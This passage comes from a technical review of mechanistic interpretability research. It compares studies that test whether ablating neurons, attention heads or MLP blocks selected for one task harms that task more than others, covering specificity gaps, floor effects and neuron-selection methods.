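Comparing ablations within each task reveals the mistake, because the severe ablation is worse for both. A stricter test therefore requires ablation X to harm task A more than Y does, and Y to harm task B more than X does. Two ablations that differed only in strength would fail this test, because the stronger one would be at least as bad for both tasks. This holds for any margins and floors, as long as more damage never improves performance. With two tasks, the test requires both specificity gaps to be positive.

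Neuropsychologists have long used double dissociations in patients with brain damage to argue that two abilities depend on separate modules. In 1995, David Plaut objected that this conclusion does not follow. He studied an artificial neural network that pronounced written words through their meanings and had no separate components for concrete and abstract words. Damage to one part of the network impaired abstract words more, and damage to another part impaired concrete words more. A double dissociation rules out damage that varies only in strength, but the two abilities may still share one system whose parts matter to them to different degrees.

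### Circuits of heads, MLP blocks and neurons

Li and Subramani applied the specificity gap to circuits, which are small sets of model parts that researchers think produce a behaviour. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, working out who receives something in a sentence with two names, picking an object's colour from a list, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a school science test. The five models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, a version of each trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3 4B.

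They paired each of 1,000 prompts per task with an altered prompt that has a different answer. One attribution method, EAP-IG, multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the answer's log probability, averaged over five steps between the prompts. The other, RelP, replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that keeps total attribution roughly constant from layer to layer. The top 10% of units by attribution formed the circuit for each prompt, and the units in at least half of these 1,000 circuits formed the circuit for the task.

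Li and Subramani then zeroed each task circuit and tested every task on 200 new prompts. As a capacity-conserved control, they zeroed random units from outside the circuit, matching the circuit's units in number and type. They did all of this twice, once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons.

| Units and method | Reuse across prompts | Loss beyond the control | Specificity gap |
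|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Reuse is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit, and the loss beyond the control is given as a share of the model's original accuracy. In the first row, ablating the circuits does far more damage than ablating random units of the same kind, but ablating another task's circuit reduces a task's accuracy almost as much as ablating its own.

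Ablating neurons produced large gaps with both methods, and replacing activations with their averages instead of zero made the gaps slightly larger. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the colour task and the two science tests. Ablating another task's neurons removed 26% to 31% on average. The neurons are therefore selective, but removing them still does considerable damage to other tasks.

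Differences in circuit size could explain part of this. In Gemma 2 2B, the colour task's circuit had about 6,900 neurons, more than five times the average of the others, so some of its gap may reflect the number of neurons ablated. The hard science test is better evidence of a specific effect. Its circuit had only about 170 neurons, while the others averaged about 2,600, yet ablating it damaged performance on the test roughly twice as much as ablating the others did.

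These neurons do not necessarily process scientific content. For the science tests and the colour task, the altered prompt had the same question with the answer options in a different order. Attribution therefore gives higher scores to neurons that track which letter is correct, while a neuron that helps determine the answer itself may hardly change between the two prompts.

Low reuse is a separate limitation. Only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical prompt recur in at least half of the task's prompts, so a task circuit leaves out most of what the model uses on any one of them. For example, ablating the neuron circuit for the task with two names did not change accuracy at all. Li and Subramani investigated this further in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns that a separate network learns to describe the residual stream with few active units. Removing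 the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the right name vary from prompt to prompt.

The two attribution methods also selected mostly different neurons for the same task. Only 16% of the neurons across their two circuits appeared in both. Both sets were selective, so a large gap between damage to the target task and damage to other tasks does not show that researchers have found the only neurons the target task depends on.

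### Whether floor effects explain the small gaps

If two ablations both reduce accuracy on a task to zero, the gap between them is zero, even if one did far more damage specific to that task. Li and Subramani counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's top choice among all tokens, so accuracy could fall to zero on every task. The sizes of their circuits suggest this floor effect occurred, though they did not test for it directly.

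At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the ablations were large. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit consisted of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and included all 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. A model that has lost so much of its network has probably stopped working, so it matters little which task's circuit researchers removed. Only two MLP blocks remain outside the addition circuit in Gemma, so no control drawn from the remaining units can match the circuit's composition.

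The RelP results fit the same explanation. Almost all of the 5.4-point average gap comes from the two Gemma models, as the table shows. The numbers of MLP blocks are calculated from the sizes and compositions that Li and Subramani report.

| Models | MLP blocks in a task's RelP circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, both versions | 4 to 13 of 26 | 13.1 and 13.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, both versions | 11 to 28 of 28 | 0.1 and 1.1 points |
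| Qwen3 4B | 16 to 28 of 36 | −1.0 points |

Ablation was selective in the models that generally lost the smallest share of their MLP blocks. Ablating the RelP circuits also did only slightly more damage than ablating their controls, as we would expect if removing that many blocks of any kind ruins the model. But there are only five models, and the Gemma models may differ from the others in ways other than the share of blocks lost.

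Smaller ablations give mixed results. When Li and Subramani used the top 1% of units instead of 10%, the addition circuit became selective in most models. At 5%, ablating most circuits still damaged other tasks about as much as their own. The results of another experiment are harder to attribute to a floor effect. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components shared by both circuits from those in only one, then ablated each group alone. Removing the exclusive components usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task they came from. For three of the tasks, removing them did little more harm than the control. Addition was again the exception. Removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

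A floor effect therefore probably explains much of the near-zero gap for the largest circuits, but not all of the lack of selectivity. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so probably few blocks serve only one task.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports a much larger matrix, with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers grouped the tasks into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. The domains are language (such as subject-verb agreement), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as what someone feels or believes).

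As in Li and Subramani's study, each prompt had a slightly altered version with a different answer. For every task, the researchers ranked neurons by the change in their activation between the two versions, multiplied by the gradient of the difference in score between the two answers. They selected the top 0.1%, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced these neurons' activations with their values on that task's altered prompts. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model preferred the right answer for both, so guessing would score 25%.

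Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the ablated neurons were selected using another task in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were selected using a task from a different domain. These averages exclude the damage that ablating neurons does to the task used to select them.

| Domain | Loss from neurons of other tasks in the domain | Loss its neurons cause in other domains | Loss from other domains' neurons |
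|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20 tasks) | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language (8 tasks) | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning (9 tasks) | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning (9 tasks) | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning dominates the overall average because its 20 tasks provide about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If every domain counts equally, the within-domain loss is about 19 points, and the ratio falls from about 10 to 8. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic in different forms, such as adding the same kinds of numbers in digits or in words, so some pairs are very similar.

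Differences in fragility cannot explain the main pattern. Comparing the first and last columns holds the domain's tasks fixed and changes only the source of the ablated neurons. Language tasks lose 20.4 points when the neurons come from other language tasks, but only 0.4 when they come from other domains. For formal reasoning, the losses are 32.0 and 1.9 points. General damage of any strength is a very poor explanation for why ablating a domain's own neurons hurts it so much more than ablating most others. The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker, because ablating its own neurons causes only about twice the loss that ablating others does, and neither comparison in the table was statistically significant.

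Accuracy also falls much less when the researchers zero the activations than when they replace them with activations from an altered prompt. The altered prompt has a different correct answer, so its activations push the model towards a mistake. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacement lowered accuracy by 32.9 points on formal reasoning and 19.6 on language. Zeroing the same neurons lowered it by 6.2 and 8.5 points, and by 0.7 in other domains. The damage is still selective, but the model can evidently do most of these tasks without the selected neurons.

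The number of ablated neurons affects the two ways of scoring in opposite directions. The results below are again from Qwen2.5-32B, with every domain weighted equally. Losses and differences are in percentage points.

| Neurons replaced | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
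| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As the ablation grows, selectivity falls steadily when measured by the ratio but nearly doubles when measured by the difference, which is closer to the specificity gap. The researchers suggest that the most selective neurons rank highest and that larger sets include more shared neurons. This is consistent with the growing difference, since larger sets also disrupt more of what the domain uses. Readers need both losses because neither score alone would show both changes.

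The study reports no ablation of random neurons and no measure of prediction on ordinary text. The missing random control matters little, because neurons selected for other domains are a stricter comparison. The lack of a test on ordinary text is a bigger problem because all 46 tasks require short, constrained answers, and replacing activations with values from closely matched prompts hardly changes the activations of general-purpose neurons. The low cross-domain losses therefore do not show that the model would still write well without the ablated neurons.

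The researchers also examined longer answers, but only one example from each ablation. After zeroing the top 5% of neurons for one domain, they asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat affects a rubber band. Without the language neurons, the model explained the physics correctly but made grammatical mistakes. It wrote grammatically but drew false conclusions when the physical reasoning neurons were zeroed instead. This is what a double dissociation would look like in ordinary writing, but the test needs repeating on many questions.

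### Whether the domains come from the test material

Tasks within a domain often share vocabulary and templates, so the matrix might reflect similar wording instead of a shared skill. The researchers ran two checks, but both measured the overlap between neurons selected for different tasks, not the effects of ablation. In the six large models, the average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

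They first repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2. It did well on the language tasks, but in the other domains it got both prompts right in only 3% to 9% of pairs. This is below chance because the model usually gave both prompts the same answer. If the wording alone created the groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 too. GPT-2's within-to-cross ratio was 2.7, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 in the large models, and fell to 1.6 without the language tasks.

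This makes it unlikely that the method would produce the domains regardless of the model. But GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models, so it differs in much more than its ability to do the tasks. Attribution is also hard to interpret when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison.

For the second check, the researchers grouped tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared these groups with the four domains, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Grouping tasks by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best of the prompt-based groupings scored 0.39 and used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole prompt as a vector. A grouping based on shared words scored 0.12.

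They also tested whether belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for similarity. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the effect was much smaller with sentence embeddings (0.14, in standardised units) than with the others (0.38 to 0.47), so some of the overlap probably reflects similar content. The researchers did not apply either check to the accuracy losses, so similar content may also partly explain the ablation results.

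### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that ablating neurons chosen for one kind of task harms related tasks more than unrelated ones. They also found little overlap between the neurons chosen for different kinds of task. These results make it hard to argue that attribution mainly finds the same general-purpose neurons for every task.

The two studies test different claims. Li and Subramani test whether a task depends more on its own neurons than on those of other tasks. The 46-task study tests whether neurons selected for one task also matter to other tasks in its domain. If they do, that would count against specificity in Li and Subramani's sense. In Li and Subramani's own results, the circuits for the two science tests overlapped much more than any other pair, which is a small example of neurons being shared within a domain.

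Off-target damage differs greatly between the two studies. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating neurons from other tasks typically reduced accuracy by more than a quarter on the four tasks sensitive to ablation. In the larger study, ablating neurons from other domains lowered performance by only 2.5 points. The two studies ablated similar numbers of neurons, but these made up about 1% of Gemma's neurons on average and only 0.1% of the larger models'. The Gemma study also removed the neurons' activations entirely, whereas the larger study replaced them with activations from closely matched prompts. Smaller models may also have to reuse more neurons across tasks. Li and Subramani say the pattern they found might not hold in larger models.

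The larger study also does not settle whether the same neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Its researchers summed each neuron's scores across a task's prompts, so a neuron with a very large effect on a few prompts could rank as highly as one with a modest effect on all of them. The set of neurons they selected could be good evidence for a domain and still omit most of what the model uses to answer a particular question.

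### Building selectivity into the choice of units

The matrix measures selectivity after researchers have chosen the units. Choosing selective units from the start would be more efficient, and an obvious method is to discard any that several tasks share.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, tried this with NeuronLLM, a method that looks for 100 "good" neurons that support a task and 100 "bad" ones that interfere with it. The four tasks, all multiple-choice, were identifying names, dividing sentences into phrases, classifying sentiment and answering common-sense questions. The attribution score used the probability of the correct option relative to the three wrong ones, so a neuron that makes every option more likely does not get a higher score. To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, the method adds up each neuron's scores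 over three versions of a question with the options in different orders.

To impair a task, Li and colleagues zeroed some good neurons and doubled the activations of some bad ones, changing 100 neurons in total. This reduced accuracy by an average of 51.4% of its original value in Llama 2 7B, 54.2% in Baichuan 2 7B and 33.0% in Llama 2 13B. Changing random neurons had almost no effect. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several mixtures of good and bad neurons for each method and reported the best.

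Some neurons appeared in the sets for all four tasks, and changing them had similar effects on every task. When Li and colleagues excluded these common neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected the task whose set they belonged to, so the matrix had a clear diagonal. When the researchers tried to improve performance on one task instead, performance on other tasks sometimes improved as well.

The diagonal is encouraging, but four tasks are a small sample of what a model can do. A neuron that supports all kinds of reading comprehension might pass this filter if it is absent from one of the four lists. Such a filter can fail badly, as most of Li and Subramani's exclusive components were no more selective than those shared between tasks. Their membership rule was also very strict, requiring a component to appear in the circuits for all 1,000 of a task's prompts. A component that appeared for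 all 1,000 addition prompts and 999 logic prompts would therefore count as exclusive to addition.

The two results are compatible, because NeuronLLM selects neurons, while Li and Subramani ran this test on heads and MLP blocks. Different tasks shared almost no neurons in their study, so they could not repeat the test on neurons. But both methods use lists of units to judge which ones are exclusive to a task, and these lists can omit units that still matter to it. Researchers therefore need to ablate the remaining units and measure the damage, as Li and colleagues did.

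Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, select units by ablation from the start, using attention heads in Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Testing every head separately is slow, so they zero many random groups of heads and measure accuracy on the target task each time. They then fit the model

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

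where y lists the accuracies, β₀ is the ordinary accuracy, Φ records which heads were off in each run, and ε is the remaining error. Each entry of x estimates how much accuracy changes when one head is off. The fitting method, Lasso, favours solutions in which most entries are zero, and the heads with the most negative entries become the task's heads. This can require up to 50 times fewer runs than searching one head at a time.

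Removing five heads lowered performance on the target task by up to 60% but left performance on unrelated tasks mostly intact. Some of this difference could arise because long maths solutions are easier to disrupt than multiple-choice answers. But the maths heads also mattered for short arithmetic questions, which this does not explain.

Bair and colleagues choose heads by the target task's accuracy alone and test other tasks afterwards, so their search does not select for heads specific to the target task. They also found "universal" heads whose removal severely damages many tasks, and the equation does not exclude them. Researchers could make the search more selective by running the same random ablations on several unrelated tasks, subtracting the average loss on those tasks from the loss on the target, and fitting the equation to the difference. Using margins or log probabilities instead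 of accuracy would reduce the effect of fragile tasks.

The equation also assumes that the effects of removing heads are additive, so it could miss heads that matter only as a group, like the critical units that did almost no harm when removed separately. The selected heads are not enough to perform a task, since keeping them while removing most of the others gave poor results.

Elhelo and colleagues went furthest by penalising off-target effects during the search, although this meant passing over units shared between tasks. But a task used to choose units is no longer an independent test of their selectivity. Researchers need to measure damage on tasks that played no part in the selection, including some closely related to the target.
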